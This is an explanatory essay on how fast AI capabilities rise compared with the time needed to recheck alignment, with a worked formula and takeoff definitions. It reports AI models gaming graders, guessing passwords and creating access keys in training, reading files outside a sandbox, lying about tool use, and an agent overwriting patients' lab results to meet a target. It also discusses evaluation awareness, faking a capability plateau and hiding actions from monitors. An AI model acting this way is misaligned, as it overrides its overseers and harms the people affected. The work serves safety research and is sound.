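# Measuring AI capability jumps against the time needed to recheck alignment

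## Why alignment has to be checked again when a model becomes more capable

Alignment is how far an AI model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A large language model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so its developers learn how it behaves afterwards, mostly by testing it. The results describe only the model that was tested and may not hold for its successor. The leading companies now release a more capable model every few months, and they have to revalidate each one. Revalidation means testing the changed model, retraining it where the tests find problems, and auditing it until people can rely on its alignment again.

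The same gain in capability may be harmless over two years but dangerous over two weeks, because checking alignment takes time. If the gain is fast, people may already be using the new model, or building its successor with it, before anyone knows whether the earlier alignment results still apply.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from this process. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

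In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn in this stage to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. The same kind of training therefore shapes both a model's skills and its conduct. Further training meant to improve its programming can also change how it behaves when a task goes badly, and the developer has to check to find out whether it has.

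During training, the developer saves copies of the model, known as snapshots. It is hard to learn much from very early ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) that may reveal little before fine-tuning. Once a snapshot is worth using, the developer usually tests it and then deploys it internally, for use by its own staff and systems. Further snapshots and tests usually follow, with outside groups running some of the tests, before the developer releases the model to chosen partners or the public.

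OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the same path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the model trains in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Before staff may use it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Staff then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Public release follows more safety tests, a review of the alerts set off during internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outside parties.

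Internal deployment matters because it is normally when a model first works on real systems. In early 2026 Anthropic was worried enough about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff got an early version on 24 February, and a small number of outside partners got the model later. By September OpenAI had a comparable check. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that staff cannot start using the model until it has been through the evaluation.

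### What an alignment test can show

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test puts the model in a situation where it could act well or badly and records which it does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much work an alignment check can involve. (Claude Fable 5.1, which appears below, is the same model with stricter safeguards.) The testers looked for lying, attempts to escape a sandbox (a sealed test environment), and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. They ran fixed scenarios and automated conversations, examined the model's internal activity, reviewed its training episodes and monitored its use by staff. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and the team generated tens of thousands more for targeted tests.

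Even extensive testing can miss rare misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in one session out of 100,000, and its developer runs 30,000 test sessions. The chance that none of them shows any misbehavior is 0.99999 to the power of 30,000, or about 74%. Yet the model would misbehave around a hundred times in ten million sessions of real use. The calculation still overstates what the test can detect, since it assumes that test sessions resemble real ones.

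Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. It also reports limited coverage of very long tasks and of settings where several AI agents work together. In one of thousands of trials that an outside partner ran with Fable 5.1, the model used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic reasonably rates the incident as low in severity, since the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test. The partner searched its older records only after this incident, and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test.

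An alignment result is evidence about one model, at its level of ability, in situations like those tested. It is only weak evidence about the next model. Testers could not have predicted Mythos 5.1's mixed results from those of older models. On Anthropic's automated audit, it scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but less likely than earlier ones to ignore an explicit constraint.

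### Why the evidence expires

A more capable model has more actions open to it. When a weak model fails to break into a locked system, the tester cannot tell whether it would hold back if it had the skill. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in its training environments, some of which are simulated desktops. It uses existing models to test each new environment for loopholes before training. While Mythos 5.1 was in training, staff noticed that some of the desktop environments rewarded destructive shortcuts. Faced with a login screen and no password, the model would guess common credentials or, in worse cases, create new access keys to get in. A full audit then flagged about half of the computer-use environments. The earlier tests had missed such hacks partly because the older, less capable models running them could not find some of them.

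Greater capability only partly explains what happened. Anthropic had also failed to recheck old environments after improving its process, and the password guessing was not new. In a follow-up test, every production Claude model guessed passwords in every trial. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of the hacks when they get much more computing time and better instructions, so a developer can narrow the gap between the checker and the model being checked.

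Some models can also distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, as reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes a good test result less reliable, because the model may behave that way only when it is observed. At the start of reinforcement learning, for example, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding episodes, although the prompts had not mentioned one. In environments concerned with alignment, the rate was around 5% by the end of training.

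Anthropic does not think that most of these episodes involved gaming the grader, and Opus 5 mentioned graders about as often on matched tasks, so the figures don't prove that awareness rises with every gain in capability. However, they count only what the model wrote down, and researchers also found unstated awareness of evaluation in its internal activity. A newer model may recognize a test scenario that fooled last year's model, so a developer who reuses the scenario could get a clean result that is weaker evidence of alignment than it was before.

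Rechecking alignment also requires people to judge whether a model's work is sound and honestly reported, which gets harder as the work gets longer and more specialised. Even capability tests, in which specialists do each task themselves to set a human baseline, are already expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two such attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time (80 working weeks for one person) and easily cost over a million dollars. A reviewer who has to decide whether an AI's solution to such a task conceals a shortcut may need less time than someone solving it from scratch, but will need much of the same expertise.

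Developers can fall back on less objective evidence or use other models as supervisors. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of Anthropic's most objective capability tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and on staff members' impressions of the model, which it called inherently subjective. The forum post *takes on takeoff* points out that methods in which one AI system supervises a slightly smarter one depend on there being no big jump between the two.

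The post's main concern about discontinuities, or abrupt jumps in capability, is broader. Alignment techniques that work before a jump may stop working after it, and their earlier success may create a false sense of security. This is an argument about what could happen, and the post also allows for milder cases, in which a model's behaviour changes a great deal but its internal structure stays mostly the same, giving developers something to work from. A gain in capability can therefore invalidate earlier evidence of alignment but does not always do so, and a developer does not know which case it is in until it has checked. OpenAI appears to have drawn a similar lesson for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also acknowledges that such documents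 cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

### Three measures of capability

How much checking a capability gain calls for depends partly on its size, which researchers measure in several ways. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The independent evaluator METR tracks it, most recently in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. Anthropic computes its own version of the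 ECI, whose scores are not comparable with the public ones. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, so lower is better, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, as Cotra and Denain explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). This loss reflects only the base model, not the capability that reinforcement learning adds, which can be substantial. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning.

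## What counts as a capability jump, and on what timescale

A capability score measures the size of a gain, but whether the gain is sudden depends on the timescale. Suppose a new model improves in two months by as much as earlier models improved in a year. A historian of technology may see an ordinary upswing, but a team that needs four months to recheck the model's alignment has already fallen behind. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a sudden gain, which differ mainly in the timescale they use. Most come from the debate over "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

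### Years of past progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which studied past technologies to learn how likely AI was to advance abruptly, gives the most exact definition of a jump. It measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier a result arrived than the previous trend predicted. Suppose the last data point, from five years ago, was 600, the trend until then was a rise of two a year, and the new result is 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and anything above that as a large one.

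Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest technological jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match a unit weight of each. That ratio rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The earlier rise was two doublings in a thousand years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more. On these round numbers, nuclear weapons arrived more than 5,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' own figure is about 7,000 years.

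The result depends heavily on which trend the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early if they extend an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years early if they extend a hyperbolic one, which climbs ever faster towards a fixed date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that choosing a trend involves judgement. For example, when a trend is flat for decades and then turns steep, the researchers may measure later gains against the steep part alone. Likewise, if AI progress is already accelerating, a new model may look like a jump against a straight line through older results but fit a steepening curve quite well.

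Ten years is also far too high a bar for deciding when to recheck a model. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, did not reach it. Neither did a 2007 jump in computer chess, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts at a bit over five years. For alignment purposes, it is better to drop the ten-year minimum and define a capability jump as a gain in what a model can do that is large compared with what the earlier trend predicted for the same period.

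Even so, past progress is a poor measure of how long safety work will take. If capabilities start rising twice as fast and keep doing so, the same gain will soon count as half as many years of progress, but testers may need just as long to check it.

### World output and time to respond

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent times, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

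The definition separates fast growth from discontinuous growth. Output could eventually double every year, and the takeoff would still be slow in Christiano's sense as long as the milder acceleration came first. Christiano expects this order because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so someone will probably build the worse version first. Even a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would transform the world.

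Economic output, however, can be a misleading measure of what models can do. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI makes up a tiny part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Output would then jump even though the technology had improved gradually.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by calendar time. As AI Impacts summarises the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length limits how people can respond. Over decades they could set up and test new institutions, but over a few days they would hardly have time to deliberate.

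In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) argues that a takeoff of months or years may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems have serious design flaws. If those systems were sound from the start, however, a takeoff of hours would be less disruptive than a gradual one. On this account, a fast takeoff is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to find and fix mistakes.

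Bostrom's categories are too broad to show whether there is enough time to recheck alignment. "Months or years" covers both two months and five years, which are very different for a team that needs six months to recheck a model. He also starts counting only at human-level AI, but developers have to recheck weaker models too.

### Calendar time and learning effort

The size of a jump can also depend on how time is measured. Jan Kulveit's post *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes progress over real time from progress over "learning time", which can be measured by learning effort, such as the number of games played or training steps completed. In the post's example, the jump in ability of DeepMind's Go-playing programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort than against real time.

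Measured in calendar time, computer Go improved suddenly. The essay *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* notes that in 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

AlphaZero followed in 2017. It began with random moves, learned by playing against itself, and within days was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. On a graph covering decades of computer Go, that improvement would look like a vertical line. But it happened gradually, over millions of games and many thousands of training steps.

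The same capability gains can look gradual on a graph against learning effort and sudden on a graph against time, and both graphs are accurate. The gain per day equals the gain per unit of learning effort multiplied by the effort spent each day, so a developer can speed up the daily gain by doing more training each week.

Learning effort is still a useful measure for a developer, who can pause training at any step and test a snapshot. Kulveit suggests testing a model regularly for deception during training, so that its developer can slow down or stop when the scores start to rise. But testers need calendar time, and they don't get more of it just because a jump takes more training games.

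### The time needed to recheck alignment

Whether a jump counts as sudden therefore depends on the timescale. The model that made a year's progress in two months arrived ten months early, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. It may have had no visible effect on world output, and it may have improved smoothly with every training step. These comparisons don't show whether its developer had time to check it.

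One commenter on Kulveit's post argues that a continuous change is practically the same as a discontinuous one when it happens faster than people can observe, decide and act. For alignment, the cycle that matters is revalidation. Revalidation time is the calendar time that adequate revalidation would take, and a large capability gain is sudden if it arrives in less time than that.

The time a developer spends on a review is different from the time needed. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview does not show that 24 hours was enough, and cutting the review to 12 hours would not have changed the time needed.

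Revalidation time is different from the time society needs to adapt. Laws, schools and labour markets change slowly, and many political institutions follow fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, imagines people living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act quickly. Forethought expects AI to create a similar problem by forcing decisions much faster than human institutions normally make them. Faster audits would not solve this, because a model that passes every alignment check and does exactly what its users want could still put people out of work faster than governments can respond.

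The time needed to invent new alignment methods is separate from the time needed for revalidation, which mostly applies existing methods. Invention is research and has no reliable schedule. Anthropic has warned that it could easily take many years to definitively solve the problem of knowing whether an alignment process has worked. Another commenter on Kulveit's post expects even a gradual takeoff of a year or two to make little difference, because the safety problems will not have easy solutions and competition will rule out a pause. This argument concerns the time needed for invention, so it could be right even if each check took only a week.

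The two can overlap, though. If a new model recognises every test its developer has, the developer cannot finish revalidation until someone devises a better test. Revalidation time then includes that research, and nobody can predict how long it will take.

### A steep curve, an unused model and a threshold

A capability curve can be smooth but extremely steep, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest. It discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Three years is shorter than many parliamentary terms, but long enough for twelve three-month alignment checks. The same curve could therefore be too fast for society to adapt to but slow enough for rechecking alignment, as long as the models do not change too much during each check.

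That condition might not hold if AI speeds up its own development. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it, though it would not strictly be one because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

A commenter raised an extreme case with Kulveit, in which a new algorithm takes a model from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that a developer with sensible oversight should notice and stop in time. This depends on tests that keep up with training and that the model cannot fool. Another commenter pointed out that a misaligned model might fake a plateau at about human level while continuing to improve.

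The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that when capabilities grow slowly, researchers may also be more likely to take each step without carefully evaluating its risks. Each gain may look too small to justify rechecking alignment, even after several have added up to a large one.

A large gain can also sit unused in a laboratory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories with no immediate economic effect, so outsiders see little of it. By Christiano's definition, no takeoff has begun, because economic output has not changed. But capabilities have still jumped, so the developer can no longer assume that its earlier alignment results apply. If the developer leaves the model switched off until revalidation is complete, the sudden gain does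 little harm.

Developers usually start using a new model internally before they release it, so the time available for checking ends when internal use begins, not on the release date.

The hardest case for these definitions is a steady gain that crosses a threshold. Grace describes how gradual improvement in aircraft led to a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft became faster and flew further after 1903, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

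A small gain in capability could also cause a large change in a model's behaviour. Suppose a model's chance of hiding a forbidden action from its monitors rises from 95% to 99.9%. If the risk of detection is independent for each action, its chance of hiding a hundred in a row rises from under 1% to about 90%. A model that had behaved well only because the monitors would probably catch it might then start to misbehave, even if its general capability scores stayed on trend.

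A model can need revalidation without having made a capability jump. A developer that rechecks only after unusually large gains would miss such a case. Grace's account of the first intercontinental missiles suggests a partial remedy. In 1957 these missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, and anyone following both trends could have forecast the leap. Testers can similarly track specific abilities, such as hiding actions from monitors, and recheck a model before it reaches a threshold, though only for thresholds they have thought of.

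## The comparison as a formula, with a worked example

Whether alignment checks keep up with a model's progress depends on three quantities. The rate of capability gain, r, is the number of points the model gains each year on some capability index. The revalidation time, T, is how long it takes to recheck alignment. The validity margin, D, is how much capability the model can gain before earlier alignment results are no longer reliable. The simple formula that combines them makes the comparison exact, but it does not come from the literature and leaves a good deal out.

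### The gain that nobody has checked

Suppose a developer's model improves by half a point a week, and staff always use the newest version. Testers copy the model and spend eight weeks checking the copy. By the time they finish, the version in use is four points ahead of the copy. This unchecked gain is r × T, where r is the rate of improvement and T is the time the check takes.

The earlier evidence covers the model in use only while rT is smaller than D, or equivalently while the ratio rT/D is below 1. If the ratio is above 1, the test results are already out of date when they arrive, and nobody knows whether the model in use is aligned, though it may well be. A ratio below 1 means the results still apply when they arrive, which is reassuring only if the results were good.

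An unchecked gain of rT is the best case, because it requires testers to keep starting checks on new copies while earlier ones are still running. If they finish each check before starting the next, the unchecked gain grows from rT to 2rT between one set of results and the next, or from four to eight points in the example.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to dangerous capabilities. It sets alert thresholds that should give warning before a model can reach a critical level between two assessments. If progress becomes too fast for this "safety buffer", Google may test more often or move the thresholds. The buffer corresponds to D and the time between assessments to T, although the buffer measures the distance to a dangerous capability, while D measures how far alignment results carry over. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored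 an earlier version of the policy at 10% for evaluation frequency because Google had not explained what the buffer was or how it decided how often to test.

### Adding the time for repairs

T is usually longer than one audit, because a model that fails needs repair and then another audit. Suppose an audit takes A weeks, a repair takes F weeks, and each audit has the same probability p of ending in a pass. The average number of audits is then 1/p, just as it takes two coin tosses on average to get a head. Every audit except the last leads to a repair, so the average number of repairs is 1/p − 1. The expected revalidation time is

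T = A/p + (1/p − 1)F.

If an audit takes three weeks, a repair takes two, and each audit has an even chance of passing, a recheck requires two audits and one repair on average, or eight weeks. The table applies this average to three rates of progress, with D set to four points.

| Points gained per year | Unchecked gain after 8 weeks | Ratio rT/D | Longest T that keeps the ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
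| 15 | 2.3 points | 0.6 | 13.9 weeks |
| 30 | 4.6 points | 1.2 | 6.9 weeks |
| 60 | 9.2 points | 2.3 | 3.5 weeks |

The slowest rate is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured on its capabilities index, the ECI, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The four-point margin is only an assumption. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about eight points, so this margin means that alignment results remain valid across half that gap.

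At 60 points a year, the developer has three and a half weeks, which is enough time for one audit but not enough to deal with a failed one. Even at 15 points a year, the margin is smaller than the table suggests, because the gap would reach 4.6 points if a team ran its checks one after another.

Raising the pass rate p from 50% to 75% cuts T from eight weeks to about 4.7, even if no step gets faster. Halving the length of the audit cuts T to five weeks. A developer might therefore gain more from training models that pass the first time than from speeding up its tests.

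Eight weeks is also only an average. One model in eight would fail three times in a row and need at least 18 weeks. In that time, a developer advancing 30 points a year would gain more than ten.

### What a pass is worth

The formula assumes that each round has the same, independent chance of success. A commenter on the forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* expects success to be correlated: either alignment is fairly easy and many methods work, or it is hard and almost none do. Suppose half of all models have a 90% chance of passing each audit and the other half have a 10% chance. Half of all models still pass the first audit, but T averages about 3.6 weeks for the first group and 48 weeks for the second. The overall average is therefore nearly 26 weeks instead of eight.

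The post itself addresses a different problem. A repair can teach a model to pass the test without making it aligned. In the post's example, 10% of newly trained models are aligned, and a test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another by a different method, a model that eventually passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, the chance probably stays at about 10%, because a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

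Discarding models that fail is expensive because only 18% would pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. Training a failed model on the test is much faster and improves the calculated ratio, since p goes up and T comes down, but passing the test is then weaker evidence that the model is aligned. The formula's reliability therefore depends on the rule for what counts as a pass, and T should include the time needed to check a repaired model with tests that weren't used in the repair.

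A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so developers cannot fully separate training from testing. It argues that what a developer leaves out of training determines both how well it can measure alignment and how much retraining costs. This seems right, so p, F and the quality of the evidence are not independent.

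A pass also means little unless we know how much misbehaviour the test catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate on a test that catches 60% of misbehaviour with the same pass rate on one that catches 99%. If neither test raises false alarms, the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second.

### A large gain in a single step

The product rT also assumes that capability rises steadily, but a single training run can deliver a large gain at once. Suppose a developer finishes one new model a year, each eight points better than the last, and needs a week to check it. If staff start using the model on the day it is finished, the unchecked gain is eight points, or twice the margin. Because the formula spreads those eight points over the year, it gives an unchecked gain of only 0.15 points and a ratio of about 0.04, which makes this early use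 look very safe.

Faster testing would shorten that week, but the old results still would not apply to any part of it. When one step is larger than D, the developer can have valid results for the whole time the model is in use only by withholding it until the check is complete.

If the gain is steep but continuous, the developer can split the step by pausing training after four points to check a snapshot. *Continuity Assumptions*, by Kulveit, argues that intermediate systems like this probably give people more than one try at getting alignment right. Pausing adds a second revalidation period, and it helps only if nobody uses the snapshot during the check.

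Withholding a new model until it has been rechecked limits exposure to the unchecked model to training and testing. T then delays access to the new model, rather than being a period in which staff use it unchecked. At 30 points a year and eight weeks per check, staff would work with a model 4.6 points behind the newest one, but they would have test results for the model they were using.

Some risk remains because a model in training already takes actions, sometimes with real tools, and someone could steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an unreleased model tested on live systems could leak data or damage something during the test, the very harm the test is supposed to predict.

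To fix this, they had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tested the approach on records of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent. They gave this simulator aids such as the original codebase, records of past tool calls and read-only network access. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is about as often as by guessing.

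A developer can withhold a model from use and still build on it. For models with critical AI research abilities, Google requires safeguards such as monitoring before external release and high-risk internal use. For further development, it requires only that the weights be secure enough. A developer following such a rule could train a successor from a model whose alignment it has not finished checking.

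### Measures that grow exponentially

Some measures, such as the time horizon, grow by doubling. It makes more sense to count their gains in doublings than in hours, because going from one hour to two is a much bigger change than going from 100 hours to 101. If the horizon doubles every d weeks and the check takes T weeks, the unchecked gain is T/d doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during the check.

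With an eight-week check and a doubling time of 16 weeks, the unchecked gain is half a doubling, which makes the horizon about 1.4 times as long. If the doubling time falls to four weeks, the gain is two doublings, and the horizon quadruples before the check is finished. This is the same formula as before with r equal to 1/d, where d is the doubling time, so D must also be measured in doublings. If alignment results stay valid for one doubling, the ratio is T/d.

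### What developers can measure today

Of the three quantities, r is the best measured, but it is still imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an uncertainty range of about 149 to 157. That range is twice as wide as the margin in the example. A trend across many models is more reliable than the gap between two, but a developer has to judge that gap when a new model arrives. The points also may not be equal steps of capability, because their spacing depends on the statistical model behind the index. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revise those anchors. The formula also requires the rate for models in internal use, which outsiders usually cannot see.

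A developer can work out A, F and p from its own records of audits and repairs, though those records show how long the work took rather than how long it needed to take. Outsiders rarely have enough information to estimate any of the three.

D is the weakest input because no developer is known to have measured how much capability a model can gain before its alignment results stop applying. The amount probably varies by behaviour.

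### How to estimate the validity margin

One way to estimate D is to treat an old model's alignment test results as a forecast for its successor. Testers run the same tests on both models and record the forecast's error and the capability gap between the models. After many such pairs, they can look for the gap at which the errors become too large. They have to set the largest acceptable error beforehand, and a stricter limit gives a smaller D.

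Williams and colleagues ran much of this test, though for a different purpose. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations and used the rates for GPT-5.2 as a simple forecast for GPT-5.4, which followed about three months later. The rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 in nine categories and by more in the other eleven, where seven rates rose and four fell. GPT-5.4 misrepresented whether it had completed its work about as often as GPT-5.2, in 259 of every 100,000 replies compared with 256. But it lied about its use of tools more than three times as often, in 207 of every 100,000 replies compared with 65.

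If a factor of 1.5 is the limit, the old results no longer held for about half of the behaviours. A developer that wants a single D should probably choose the smallest margin among the behaviours that could do serious harm. However, rates in the study often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed its system prompts (standing instructions to the model). Capability therefore did not cause all of the drift.

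The researchers also tried forecasting the new model's misbehaviour instead of relying on old results. They took real conversations with the old model, had the new one write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. In the eleven categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this forecast was more accurate than the old rate in eight. Across all 20 categories, it was no more accurate on average, and it underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replaying conversations could still show, before the full audit is finished, that old results no longer apply.

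Agents under pressure to meet a target provide a harsher test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a model can reach its target only by breaking a rule. In one, a model has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30. One tested model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify.

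The researchers ran nine pairs of older and newer models through the same scenarios. The rate of serious violations rose in four pairs and fell in five, but only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. In the other seven pairs, the older model's rate may have been a reasonable estimate of the newer model's, or 80 runs per model may have been too few to show the difference.

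The capability gap between the two GPT models is roughly seven points. GPT-5.1 scores 151, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* profile, and GPT-5.5 scores about eight points above GPT-5's 150. The violation rate more than tripled across that gap, so D was probably less than seven points for OpenAI's models on this test. This estimate comes from a single pair of models, and drawing a curve would take dozens.

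D also depends on the kind of evidence. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used automated searches to find prompts that made four generations of Google's Gemma models produce harmful content. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the successful attacks on one generation worked on another. A list of known weaknesses may therefore expire within one generation, even if the overall rate of harmful answers changes little. Results can expire for one type of input and not for another. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks that combined text with images succeeded 18% more often on newer GPT models than on older ones, while text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often.

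In the worst case, D is close to zero. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a small language model that behaved well in tests but became unsafe after a single training step on harmless data, and was still much less safe after hundreds more. The researchers made the model fragile on purpose, so ordinary models may not behave this way, but the experiment shows that testing a model's outputs cannot guarantee any particular margin. The estimates above describe how models have usually changed, and a model that hides its goals might not change that way.

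Developers could make better estimates without new science. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. A developer could plot this share against the capability gap for every snapshot it saves. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer, so testers would have to score those separately.

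Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* (2026) publish safety comparisons between versions, so outsiders have some data. They could also replay public conversations, but in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times as large for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for other kinds. Few researchers have followed the same tests across many releases. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which introduces a broad alignment benchmark, leaves this for future work.

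Until someone measures D properly, a developer can calculate how large it would have to be. If a check takes eight weeks and capability rises 15 points a year, alignment results would have to hold over a gain of 2.3 points, which is plausible for many behaviours. At 60 points a year, they would have to hold over a gain of 9.2 points, which is more than the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT's violation rate tripled over about seven points, which suggests that the results for some behaviours would not hold over a gain that large.

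## How fast capabilities are rising, and which measures show it

Researchers estimate r, the rate of capability gain, from the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index or pretraining loss, and these measures show different trends. Progress on the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024, by 40% to about threefold depending on the method. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell between 2023 and late 2025, then began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026. A developer's choice of measure therefore affects how much it expects a model to improve during an eight-week alignment check, and whether it notices a speed-up.

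### Time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the model the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the time people took, and the horizon is the time at which that chance falls to 50%. The model may finish such tasks much faster than people do.

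When METR published the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates show faster growth. Epoch AI finds that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would cut the doubling time to five months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months on METR's plot before the plot's latest update. In a year, the horizon becomes 3.3 times as long if it doubles every seven months and eight times as long if it doubles every four.

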